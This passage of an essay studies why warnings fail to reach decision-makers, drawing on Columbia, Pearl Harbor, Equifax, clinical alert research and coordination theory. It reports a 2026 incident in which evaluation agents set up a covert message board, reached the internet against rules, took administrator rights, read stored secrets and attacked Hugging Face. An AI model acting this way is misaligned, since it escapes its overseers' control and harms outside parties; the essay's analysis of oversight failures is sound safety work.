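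Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the assessment team, made the remaining request. He emailed a manager in his own engineering directorate instead of going through the people running the mission. According to the Board, this route made the request look like something the engineers would find useful, when they thought it essential. After learning there would be no pictures, Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

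The Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures, although the shuttle's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris. Managers had come to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem, an example of the normalisation Vaughan had described. They also put the burden of proof on the engineers, who needed pictures of the wing to show that it was badly damaged but could not get them without first showing that it might be. An organisation can avoid this problem by requiring less evidence to investigate than to take drastic action.

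Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Nobody can say whether pictures would have saved them. In a study for the Board, NASA judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left one another messages on an internal server, and some accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI later traced the first stray file to 20 April. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone noticed the file at the time.

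Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or how serious it thought the matter. Split information fits best, because one part of the company knew and another did not six weeks later, but it does not explain why the team's observation went no further. The team may have thought such behaviour was ordinary. OpenAI describes cheating by models in training as a common problem that it works on constantly, and when it later reviewed one training run, it found that attempts to probe the surroundings became more frequent during the run. People who watch a rate rise gradually may not notice that it has become high. But the team could equally have been worried and stayed quiet, or have reported it to somebody who did nothing.

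On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to agents scanning the research network, and the on-call responders saw no need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this alert and the late-May observation as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June failure was different from the May one because the warning reached the people whose job was to judge it, and they misjudged it.

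Normalisation is the most likely cause, because agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are supposed to hack. The burden of proof may also have contributed. OpenAI wrote that the staff advised that stopping the run "was not required", which suggests that they were asking whether they had to stop it rather than whether it was safe to continue. This is weak evidence, since it rests on three words in a report written two months later. It is also not public whether the responders knew what the other team had seen in May, or how many alerts they were handling that day, which matters because overloaded staff tend to dismiss more alerts. They seem to have missed the most serious fact, that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before.

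The agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found the unauthorised access. They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used.

This was a quick and competent response to a compromised server, but the leaders in charge of it did not know that separate agents had been working together. OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board and the significance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company's own on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier. Information failed to get from a research team to security staff, and it also seems to have been lost among the people who handled incidents.

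"Not apparent" could mean that nobody told the leaders about the message board, or that a line in somebody's notes mentioned it and the leaders did not see why it mattered. A shared incident log might have helped in the first case. In the second, they needed a specialist on the call to explain what cooperation between agents implied. The rebuild also erased the messages from the working server, removing the symptom most likely to prompt someone to raise the question again.

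On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and by the next day agents had set up another message board and reached the internet again. Resuming the evaluations is the step that most resembles Challenger, because the people responsible lacked a fact that others in the organisation had. But the engineers at Thiokol had said plainly that launching was dangerous, whereas there is no evidence that anybody at OpenAI argued against restarting.

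The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July. None of the four causes applies, because nobody at OpenAI had a warning to pass on. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that the company's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI wrote to it as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The 17 July date for this message comes from OpenAI's written report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

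Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over one of its servers. Someone who knew that and read Hugging Face's announcement might have wondered whether the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI has not said who made the enquiry, but it could well have come from someone who checked on suppliers and had never heard of the July outage. That would explain the missed connection.

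At 12.03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the same internal server. Responders traced it to the same evaluation as in June and began stopping the runs at 17.37. In the intervening period of about five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. This was still a far better result than in June. The responders may have acted differently because they had dealt with a serious compromise in between, or because misused credentials alarm security staff more than scanning does. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

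On 20 July, while cleaning up, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, as OpenAI said publicly on 21 July.

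OpenAI learned what its agents had done because the responders, as a routine courtesy, warned another company about leaked passwords. If they had only deleted the files, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

Nearly everything known about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, after the May observation, the June alert and the outage. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, and the escalation protocol it announced in August is partly meant to catch early warnings like these.

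### Warnings that did reach the top

Some warnings at OpenAI reached executives but changed little. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, September 2026) reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the breach to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the employees, the executives added no new safeguards and replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

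These employees had overcome any reluctance to speak up, had not come to see the problem as normal and had written to people with authority. The burden of proof is the closest explanation, since testing continued by default, but by the employees' account the executives did not ask for better evidence. They gave a deadline as their reason, which means they had received the warning and put the deadline first, so better channels would not have changed the decision. Outsiders can't judge how specific the warning was, because the New York Times saw the messages but did not publish them in full, and the employees spoke anonymously.

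The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Staff worried mainly that outsiders could steal the company's technology, a different danger from agents getting out. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

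Ignoring a warning can make the next one less likely, because staff who conclude that warnings achieve nothing may stop giving them, as some of Milliken's interviewees had.

A senior person's reaction to bad news can have a similar effect. According to employees cited by Frenkel and colleagues, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, said it felt as though OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

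Stuckey was more helpful in a second case. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit security research group, said that his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme. He said it reached the right engineers only after he wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, all of whom responded. OpenAI's spokesman told the reporters that the company takes all such reports seriously and acted immediately on the flaws. Both cases concern outsiders, and two are far too few to show how Stuckey treats his own staff.

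### Did the signals only become clear afterwards?

OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The qualification is reasonable because knowing an outcome can change how people judge the evidence that came before it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People told that a particular outcome had occurred thought it had been more likely all along than people told no outcome did. Being told the outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant. Vaughan similarly argued that the signs of danger before the Challenger disaster, which look obvious in a report, had reached the engineers one at a time, mixed with reassuring ones.

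The fictional Larkfield logs 300 strange acts by its agents in three months, and one of them is the start of a break-in. An investigator who already knows about the break-in will find that entry within minutes, but the staff also had 299 other entries that may have looked much like it. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar observations in May and June came to nothing, and without that number nobody can say how much the important ones stood out.

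The breach was easier to see coming in hindsight, but that excuses the failure to predict it more than the failure to report what people saw. If an agent reaches the internet against rules OpenAI has already set, staff can recognise the violation without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. Telling a senior colleague is also much less disruptive than stopping a run, so it should require much less evidence. However, passing on all 300 entries would have left a manager hardly better informed, so somebody would have had to pick out the few that broke a rule.

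It is also unclear how much an earlier response would have helped. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's statement, which said only that the company might have responded sooner. OpenAI rebuilt a server and added restrictions on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The same repairs in late June might only have made the second escape happen sooner. To prevent the breach, the leaders would probably have had to know that the agents were cooperating and keep the evaluations stopped until somebody understood why.

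### Routes around a blocked manager

Wardle got past a stalled queue because he had friends inside the company. A safety procedure can't depend on such connections. Many employees know somebody senior, but the most important warning may come from a junior engineer who doesn't.

After Challenger, NASA created an anonymous safety reporting system for staff and contractors. The system was in place when engineers wanted photographs of Columbia, but the requests that the Board traced went through managers and engineering supervisors instead. The engineers needed someone to order the pictures within days, and a system that sends concerns away for review is poorly suited to that.

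California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

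Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken in response. An anonymous reporter therefore needs some way to receive these updates, such as a case number on an outside website. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

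These rules deal with some causes of silence much better than others. Anonymity reduces the fear of being known as a complainer, and monthly updates may persuade people that reporting is not futile. Sharing reports with directors bypasses managers who would rather contain a problem. Under the good-faith standard, employees do not have to prove a danger before reporting it. But employees who have come to see a behaviour as normal won't report it through any channel, and those who know only part of a problem may not realise there is anything to report.

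The law's definitions exclude many other cases. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have the right to use the channel, so a researcher who happens to notice something odd may not qualify. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May 2026 might in good faith have considered it a nuisance, far short of a catastrophe. A company can open its channel more widely than the law requires, as OpenAI has done with its Integrity Line.

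Timing would also have been a problem. If a member of that team had filed a report on 26 May, the first monthly update would have been due around 26 June. The breach began on 11 July, 46 days after the observation, and the directors might not have seen the report until late August. The law sets these intervals as minimum requirements, and a company that took the report seriously would presumably move faster. Still, this kind of channel is better suited to a persistent weakness, such as the poor monitoring the two employees described in their emails, than to an agent that is already loose.

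Very little is known about how often employees use these channels or what happens when they do. From January 2027 the state's Attorney General must publish anonymised annual totals of the reports that employees make to that office. The Act also protects employees from retaliation for making those reports. Companies do not have to publish how many reports they receive internally.

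## Acknowledgement and verified receipt

The *Titanic*'s wireless operator answered the *Mesaba*'s ice report with "Received, thanks". This was true, but the *Mesaba*'s operator could not tell from it whether the captain had seen the report. Such an answer can do harm if it leads the sender to stop trying to reach the person who needs the message.

An acknowledgement is any signal that a machine or person sends back in answer to a message. Verified receipt is an acknowledgement that gives the sender evidence that a named person able to act has received and understood the warning. Most acknowledgements fall well short of this.

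Acknowledgement helps because it can expose a failure while the sender still has time to try again. Four of the seven stages between a danger and a decision come after the sender issues the warning. If each of the four works 95% of the time, independently of the others, 81% of warnings get through them all. A sender who can tell whether the message arrived, and who resends it until it does, raises that to 86%. If she can also tell whether someone read it, the figure is 90%, and if she can tell whether the reader understood it as she meant it, 95%. A purely automatic acknowledgement usually raises the figure only to 86%.

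### Seven levels of receipt

| Level | Evidence for it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the server | The sender's mail program reports no error | That the message reached a mailbox |
| Delivered | A delivery report, or an automatic reply from the mailbox | That anybody looks at that mailbox |
| Opened | A read receipt, or a log entry recording a click | That the person read the message and did not just clear it from the screen |
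| Read by a person | A reply that mentions something particular to the message | That the reader took it as the sender meant it |
| Understood | The receiver restates the danger and the sender agrees | That the receiver has the power to do anything about it |
| Accepted by someone able to act | A named person with the necessary decision rights takes responsibility | That this person will act in time |
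| Acted on | Someone checks the result, for example that the run has stopped | That the action was the right one, and complete |

Verified receipt corresponds to the sixth level. The emails that Optus sent to a retired government address reached only the second. Even the seventh level needs care. OpenAI's staff reported a complete shutdown, then found a workload still running six days later.

An automatic reply is hard to place on this scale because it is worded like a person's answer. "Thank you for your report, which we take very seriously" may come from a rule that sends the same sentence to everyone, and then it is evidence only that the report was delivered. A reply with a case number is a little better, since the person reporting can quote it when she telephones. An out-of-office message is perhaps the most useful kind, because she learns from it that the recipient probably won't read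 the warning today.

A written restatement used to be decent evidence that a person had read a warning, but AI assistants have made it much weaker. An assistant that manages someone's inbox can summarise the warning accurately and promise that the team is looking into it, even though nobody on the team has seen the warning or the reply. A sender who needs to be sure that someone has read the warning can telephone the recipient.

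An acknowledgement from an on-call responder's phone shows that somebody pressed a button, but people may do that while half asleep or to stop the noise. In many paging systems, pressing "acknowledge" also stops the page from going to the next person on the list. Suppose Larkfield's responder presses it at 3.04 a.m. and falls asleep again. Her colleagues can see that somebody has acknowledged the alert, and the system will not wake anyone else. This is worse than if she had slept through the page, which would have gone to the next person after ten minutes. A safer design would let the button delay the next page for only a few minutes, unless the responder also enters a line about what she has found.

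### Opened alerts in US veterans' clinics

Hospitals have measured the gap between opening a message and acting on it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) examines a veterans' medical centre in Houston and its five satellite clinics. When a radiologist marked a scan or X-ray as critically abnormal, the records system alerted the clinician who had ordered it. Between November 2007 and June 2008, 123,638 imaging tests produced 1,196 such alerts.

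Two weeks after each alert, the researchers checked whether anyone had opened it, which the system counted as acknowledging it. A reviewer who did not know whether the alert had been opened then searched the patient's records for any response, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If there was none, the researchers telephoned the clinician. They allowed four weeks for follow-up because the findings were not immediately life-threatening.

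Nobody had opened 217 of the alerts (18.1%), and 92 (7.7%) had no timely follow-up. Clinicians failed to follow up in time on 7.3% of the alerts they had opened and 9.7% of those they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that had no timely follow-up.

Whether an alert had been acknowledged was therefore a poor guide to whether the patient received care. Clinicians dealt with 196 of the 217 unopened alerts anyway, often because they had found the report by another route or a colleague had seen it. An administrator who judged the clinics by their 82% acknowledgement rate would have worried about many patients who were receiving care and overlooked most of those who were not. Of the 92 missed results, 26 led to a new diagnosis, 11 of them cancer.

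The system probably contributed to the problem, because an alert disappeared from the clinician's screen once somebody opened it. A doctor who clicked on one between patients, meaning to come back to it, lost her reminder. Singh and colleagues recommended that an alert stay on the screen until the clinician had signed it and stated what she had done.

When someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the test, the system alerted both of them as a safeguard, but in 24% of these cases neither opened the alert. Single recipients left 12% of their alerts unopened. If two recipients each missed 12% independently, both would miss only about 1.4% (0.12 × 0.12).

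This comparison is biased against double alerts, because many of them concerned tests ordered by trainees, who spent at most a day in the clinic every two weeks. But even after the researchers adjusted for the type of clinician and other differences, alerts sent to two people had about twice the odds of going unopened and of not being followed up in time. The follow-up result is less certain, because the raw rates of missed follow-up, 8.7% with two recipients and 6.6% with one, were not statistically significantly different.

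Each recipient may have assumed that the other was dealing with the warning. Seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned said, unprompted, that somebody else was responsible. An observational study at one centre can't show that this was the cause, and the clinicians had an obvious reason to say it. Still, the study is a good reason to ask one recipient to accept the warning by name.

Alerts accompanied by a telephone call had much better results. When the radiologist also spoke to a clinician and the patient was not admitted to hospital, only 3 of 206 alerts lacked timely follow-up, compared with 84 of 745 purely electronic alerts. Some of that difference must come from the choice of cases, because radiologists were required to call only about the most urgent findings, which a clinician would be unlikely to neglect anyway.

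Later work on laboratory tests suggests that unfamiliar results are less likely to receive timely follow-up. *Notification of abnormal lab test results* (2010) examined 1,163 automatic alerts and found that those pointing to a new diagnosis had about seven times the odds of lacking timely follow-up, compared with those about a condition already known. An AI developer should expect a similar pattern, since a responder knows what to do about a familiar fault but may have to work out what an unfamiliar one means.

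### Read-back in aviation and medicine

Read-back is the usual way to find out whether the receiver has understood. In air traffic control it works like this:

1. The controller names the aircraft and gives an instruction, such as a new altitude.
2. The pilot repeats the instruction and the aircraft's call sign.
3. The controller compares what she hears with what she meant. Controllers call this hear-back.
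4. If the two differ, she corrects the pilot, who repeats the corrected instruction. If they match, she usually says nothing more.

Laboratories use a similar method when they report an urgent result by telephone. The nurse who answers writes down the patient's name, the test and the value, and reads them back from the paper. The caller then confirms or corrects them.

In 1990s studies of recorded radio traffic, including Cardosi's *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994), pilots made errors in at most 1% of read-backs, and controllers failed to correct about 40% of those errors. At these rates, 10,000 instructions would produce up to 100 wrong read-backs, and controllers would miss about 40% of them. If each wrong read-back reflected a real misunderstanding and not a slip of the tongue, read-back would leave fewer than half as many mistakes as no check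 at all.

A 40% miss rate is high for professionals whose job includes listening for errors. Controllers, like pilots, tend to hear what they expect, and because nearly every read-back is correct, they are poorly prepared to notice a wrong one. Pilots made more errors as controllers' messages became more complex, so researchers recommended shorter messages.

Pilots also do not always read back the whole message. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix studied the control centres that guide aircraft into and out of airports, and found that full read-backs rose from 60% in 1996 to more than 82% in 2004. In the remaining cases, the controller could not check part of the message.

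Barenfanger and colleagues (2004, *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*) had laboratory staff who telephoned results ask the recipients to repeat them. In 822 calls, this revealed 29 errors, or 3.5%. The rate is not directly comparable with the pilots', because each call contains several facts that can go wrong. It also counts only the errors that were noticed. If laboratory staff overlooked wrong read-backs as often as controllers did, there would have been about 48 errors in all, 19 of them unnoticed.

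In both settings the sender and the receiver already agree on what the words mean. A pilot who can repeat "descend to 3,000 feet" knows what to do. In an AI incident, the difficulty is more often in understanding what the message means. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call responders could surely have repeated word for word that agents were scanning the research network, since they went on to explain why. A useful read-back would have included what they thought the scanning implied, so that somebody could disagree. When a danger is unfamiliar, the receiver should therefore restate the warning in her own words and repeat word for word only details such as names, times and job numbers.

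### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 27 November 1941 the US War Department warned Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that talks with Japan had practically ended and that "hostile action" was "possible at any moment". The message ordered him to carry out reconnaissance and any other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians, and to report what he had done.

Within an hour Short had put his forces on the lowest of three levels of alert, which dealt with sabotage. The two higher levels would have prepared them for an air attack. He then reported to Washington: "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." The Army's Pearl Harbor Board gives the text in *Critical Period*, a chapter of its 1944 report.

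This reply was better evidence than most acknowledgements. In it, a named commander with full authority identified the message he was answering and stated what he had done. From those few words, a reader in Washington could have seen that Short was guarding against saboteurs and had not mentioned an attack from outside.

Short's reply reached people in Washington. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, wrote "Noted" on it, and the head of the War Plans Division initialled a rubber stamp with the same word. The reply also bore the stamp of the Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, but not his initials, and he later did not remember the message. It had been filed behind a reply from General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, which Marshall did initial. The Board found no record that anybody had objected to Short's choice. The War Department had sent similar warnings to the Philippines,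 Panama and the West Coast, and all three commanders reported stronger measures than Short's. A clerk comparing the four replies might have noticed that one was different.

Short's reply also did not mention the order to carry out reconnaissance, and apparently nobody in the War Department noticed. According to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), he thought the order was a mistake in wording because he believed Marshall knew that the Navy had taken over reconnaissance. A full read-back would have made him either repeat the order or question it.

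The silence that followed reinforced the error. Short testified that when he reported his action and nobody commented, he was "a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it", since Washington had far more information than he did. He had lost his command because of the attack and had every reason to spread the blame, but the inference was a natural one. Pilots draw the same inference many times a day, and it is fairly safe because the controller is on the same frequency and has a duty to listen. Short had no assurance that anybody was comparing his reply with the warning, and ten days passed without a correction.

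On the morning of 7 December, Marshall learned that Japanese diplomats had instructions to deliver a note at 1 p.m. Washington time, and he sent his Pacific commanders one more warning to be on the alert. The Army's radio could not get through to Honolulu, so the signals office used commercial telegraph. The message left Washington at about 6.47 a.m. Hawaiian time and reached the telegraph company's Honolulu office by 7.33. The attack began at 7.55. A motorcycle messenger brought the message to Short's headquarters at 11.45, and Short's staff had the decoded text shortly before 3 p.m.

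Washington had only evidence that the telegraph company had accepted the message and an estimate of the delivery time. If Marshall's office had asked for an answer within 30 minutes and telephoned when none came, Short might have had a little over half an hour's notice. That would have helped gun crews somewhat, but sending the correction at some point in the previous ten days would probably have helped more.

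### Equifax, 2017

In March 2017 the US government alerted Equifax, a company that keeps credit records on most American adults, to a critical flaw in the widely used software Apache Struts. On 9 March Equifax's security team emailed the alert to more than 400 people and told anyone responsible for a system running Struts to install the fix, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018).

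The email about the flaw never reached the people who should have repaired the website where Equifax's customers disputed errors in their credit files. Equifax officials later said the list of recipients was out of date, according to *Data Protection*, a 2018 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Attackers found the flaw in that website on 10 March, the day after the email, by scanning Equifax's systems. They began taking personal data on 13 May and continued for about 76 days before the company noticed. They obtained the records of more than 140 million people.

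Read receipts would not have helped much, because counting responses from the people on a list doesn't reveal who was left off it. Suppose the list had exactly 400 names and 396 of those people opened the email. The security team would have seen a 99% success rate, even though the people who mattered were not on the list.

The security team could instead have required a named person to report that the repair was in place on each system that used Struts. Any system without a report would then have stood out. This requires an up-to-date inventory of the software each system uses. Equifax did scan its network for the flaw about a week after the email, a sensible check that did not depend on anyone's email, but the scan missed the website too. The theft began 65 days after the email, which left plenty of time to follow up on a missing report.

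The email's instruction was for anyone who had the software, so each reader had to decide whether it applied to them. Equifax later dismissed a senior executive, Graeme Payne, for failing to forward the email. He objected that a senior vice-president could not be expected to forward every such alert to staff several levels below him. Whether or not the dismissal was fair, a procedure that depended on him forwarding the email was weak.

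### A specimen acknowledgement

Suppose that a researcher at Larkfield has reported an agent inside a hospital's appointment system, and that the call comes back at 3.15 a.m. A good acknowledgement might run:

> "This is Helen Marsh, duty incident commander. I have your warning about evaluation 41. I understand that one agent has logged in to a hospital's appointment system with a password it found online, and that it is still connected. I am allowed to stop the evaluation and will do so by 3.20. I will ring you at 3.30, whether or not it has stopped."

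The researcher now knows who has the warning. A reply from "the security team" would put her in the same position as the two clinicians in Houston, who could each believe the other was responsible. If Marsh lacks the authority to stop the evaluation, she should say so and name the person she is about to call.

The sentence beginning "I understand that" lets the researcher correct any mistake, such as the number of agents or which hospital the system belongs to. She must answer, even if only with "correct", because otherwise Marsh, like Short, has to guess what the silence means.

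A stated action and a deadline let other people check on Marsh. Anyone can see at 3.20 whether the evaluation has stopped, whereas "We're looking into it" can be true for days. Because they have agreed a time for the next report, if 3.30 passes without a call, the researcher knows that something has gone wrong and can ring Marsh or go above her.

A restatement of this kind might have helped OpenAI during the July 2026 outage. If one of the leaders had described the incident aloud, the on-call staff who knew about the agents' message board could have noticed that the description left it out. But they would have needed to be on the call and to think the message board mattered.

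### Whether there is time

People who work under pressure often say they have no time for read-backs. In *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, a 2012 survey of 92 surgical staff at one hospital, doctors and nurses strongly agreed that read-backs reduce errors. They also rated lack of time among the biggest obstacles, with doctors typically giving it 4 out of 5 and nurses 5.

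The measured time needed for acknowledgement is short. Prinzo and colleagues found that an aircraft and a controller exchanged about 13 messages in 76 seconds of airtime, or roughly six seconds each. Marsh's acknowledgement takes about half a minute to say. In the vague version of Larkfield's procedure, a misunderstanding left an agent running for seven and a half hours. Spending 30 seconds on every warning would save as much time as it used if it prevented one such delay in every 900 warnings. Barenfanger and colleagues found an error in about one call in 28, although most errors would cause far shorter delays.

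The objection is stronger when there are many alerts. A responder who gave a full acknowledgement to 50 alerts in a night would spend 25 minutes talking, so Larkfield should reserve full acknowledgements for warnings that need a decision from someone else.

When the damage grows by the second, the researcher should not wait for Marsh's answer before doing anything she is allowed to do herself. If Marsh can stop the run with one command, she should do so before she finishes speaking. She can ring afterwards and say "I stopped evaluation 41 at 3.16". That takes a few seconds, and the researcher can check it on her own screen.

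## What acknowledgements cannot guarantee

If the line fails just as the researcher answers "correct" at the end of Marsh's call, Marsh can't tell whether her restatement was right. She could ring back, but then the researcher might wonder whether her second answer had got through. Every acknowledgement leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived, and another acknowledgement only moves the doubt to the other side. This hardly matters when Marsh can stop the evaluation by herself, but it matters much more when two parties must act together or not at all.

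### The two generals

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975 as a story about two groups of gangsters. The computer scientist Jim Gray retold it with generals in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978), and his version became the standard one. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at the same time they win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

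Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no exchange of messages can make a joint attack certain. In plain words, the proof runs as follows:

1. If no message arrives, the second general never hears of the plan, so there is no joint attack.
2. Suppose that some plan does work, and take the one that needs the fewest messages to arrive. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived, because nothing comes back.
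3. A safe plan never lets one general attack alone. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message goes missing.
4. The last message then makes no difference, and the generals could do without it. But this plan was supposed to need the fewest messages, so no such plan can exist.

The proof holds even on a night when every messenger gets through, because each general has to allow for failures that might have happened.

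A numerical example shows why more confirmations don't help. Suppose Larkfield and a second invented company, Ashdown, want to pause training together, and each message has a 10% chance of being lost. They agree in advance how many messages must pass between them. The sender of the last message pauses after sending it, and the receiver pauses when it arrives.

| Messages required | Both pause | One pauses alone | Neither pauses |
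|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

A longer chain of acknowledgements makes it rarer for one company to pause alone, but only because it makes any pause rarer. However long the chain is, one company pauses alone once for every nine times they pause together. The companies would do better to require only one message and send five copies of it. If the copies go missing independently, all five will be lost only once in 100,000 times. Some uncertainty remains, but few organisations would refuse to act over a risk that small.

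### Common knowledge

The generals lack what logicians call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses write E*φ* for "everyone knows *φ*" and E²*φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*". Common knowledge, C*φ*, requires every level at once:

C*φ* = E*φ* and E²*φ* and E³*φ* and so on.

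The higher levels can change what people are able to work out, as a well-known puzzle shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own, so both know that somebody is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both always answer no.

Now suppose the father begins by telling the children together that at least one of them is muddy. Both still say no to the first question, but yes to the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known straight away that he was the muddy one. The father told the children something they both knew already, but now Alice also knows that Bob knows it. Telling each child the same thing privately would not have helped them.

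A joint attack can be guaranteed only if it is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove that where messages may fail, exchanging them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway.

They mention one useful exception. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. If Larkfield and Ashdown met in January and agreed to pause at noon on 1 March, they would need no message on the day. But if either company may cancel the pause by sending an email, the problem returns, because the company that cancels can't be sure the other has received it.

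The generals' problem remains unsolvable even if they don't have to attack at exactly the same time, because the proof relies only on the requirement that neither attacks alone. Relaxing the timing does help when messages always arrive within a known time limit and only the exact delay is uncertain. The parties can then act within a fixed time of each other, which is good enough for most purposes. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a definition of common knowledge that can be used in changing situations where the traditional kind never arises.

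### The electronic mail game

A sensible company would settle for good odds rather than the certainty the generals insist on. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that even good odds can be surprisingly hard to get.

In Rubinstein's game, two players each choose between two actions, and only one player can see the circumstances that determine which action is better. Here the players are Larkfield and Ashdown, and the actions are carrying on and pausing. The payoffs below are invented, but they keep Rubinstein's condition that a player loses more by taking the risky action alone than it gains when both take it.

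| | In ordinary times | In danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | 10 each | 0 each |
| Both pause | 0 each | 10 each |
| One pauses alone | −20 for that company, 0 for the other | −20 for that company, 0 for the other |

Only Larkfield learns whether there is a danger. If there is, its computer automatically sends a message to Ashdown's, which automatically confirms it. Larkfield's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message is lost. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost. Each company sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and then chooses.

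The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* puts the chance of the ordinary situation at 51% and of the other at 49%. With those figures, the reasoning goes like this:

1. In ordinary times Larkfield sends nothing and has no reason to pause, so it carries on.
2. Suppose Ashdown has received nothing. Either times are ordinary (0.51), or there is a danger and the message went missing (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The chance that times are ordinary is 0.51 / 0.559, or about 91%. In that case Larkfield is carrying on, so Ashdown carries on too.
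3. Suppose Larkfield has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either its message went missing (0.1), or Ashdown's confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The first is slightly more likely, at 10/19 or about 53%, and then Ashdown is carrying on, as step 2 showed. Even if Ashdown would certainly pause in the other case, pausing would earn Larkfield (10/19) × (−20) + (9/19) × 10, or about −5.8 on average. Carrying on costs nothing, so Larkfield carries on.
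4. Suppose Ashdown has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. It is again 53% likely that its own message went missing. Larkfield would then be in the position described in step 3, so Ashdown carries on.

The same calculation applies after every message, so the companies never pause, however many confirmations they exchange. If messages could never go missing, they could both pause whenever there was a danger and gain 10 each. If only one message in a million went missing, they would send about a million on average before one was lost, and they still would not pause. Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and it is hard to believe that two real companies would behave this way.

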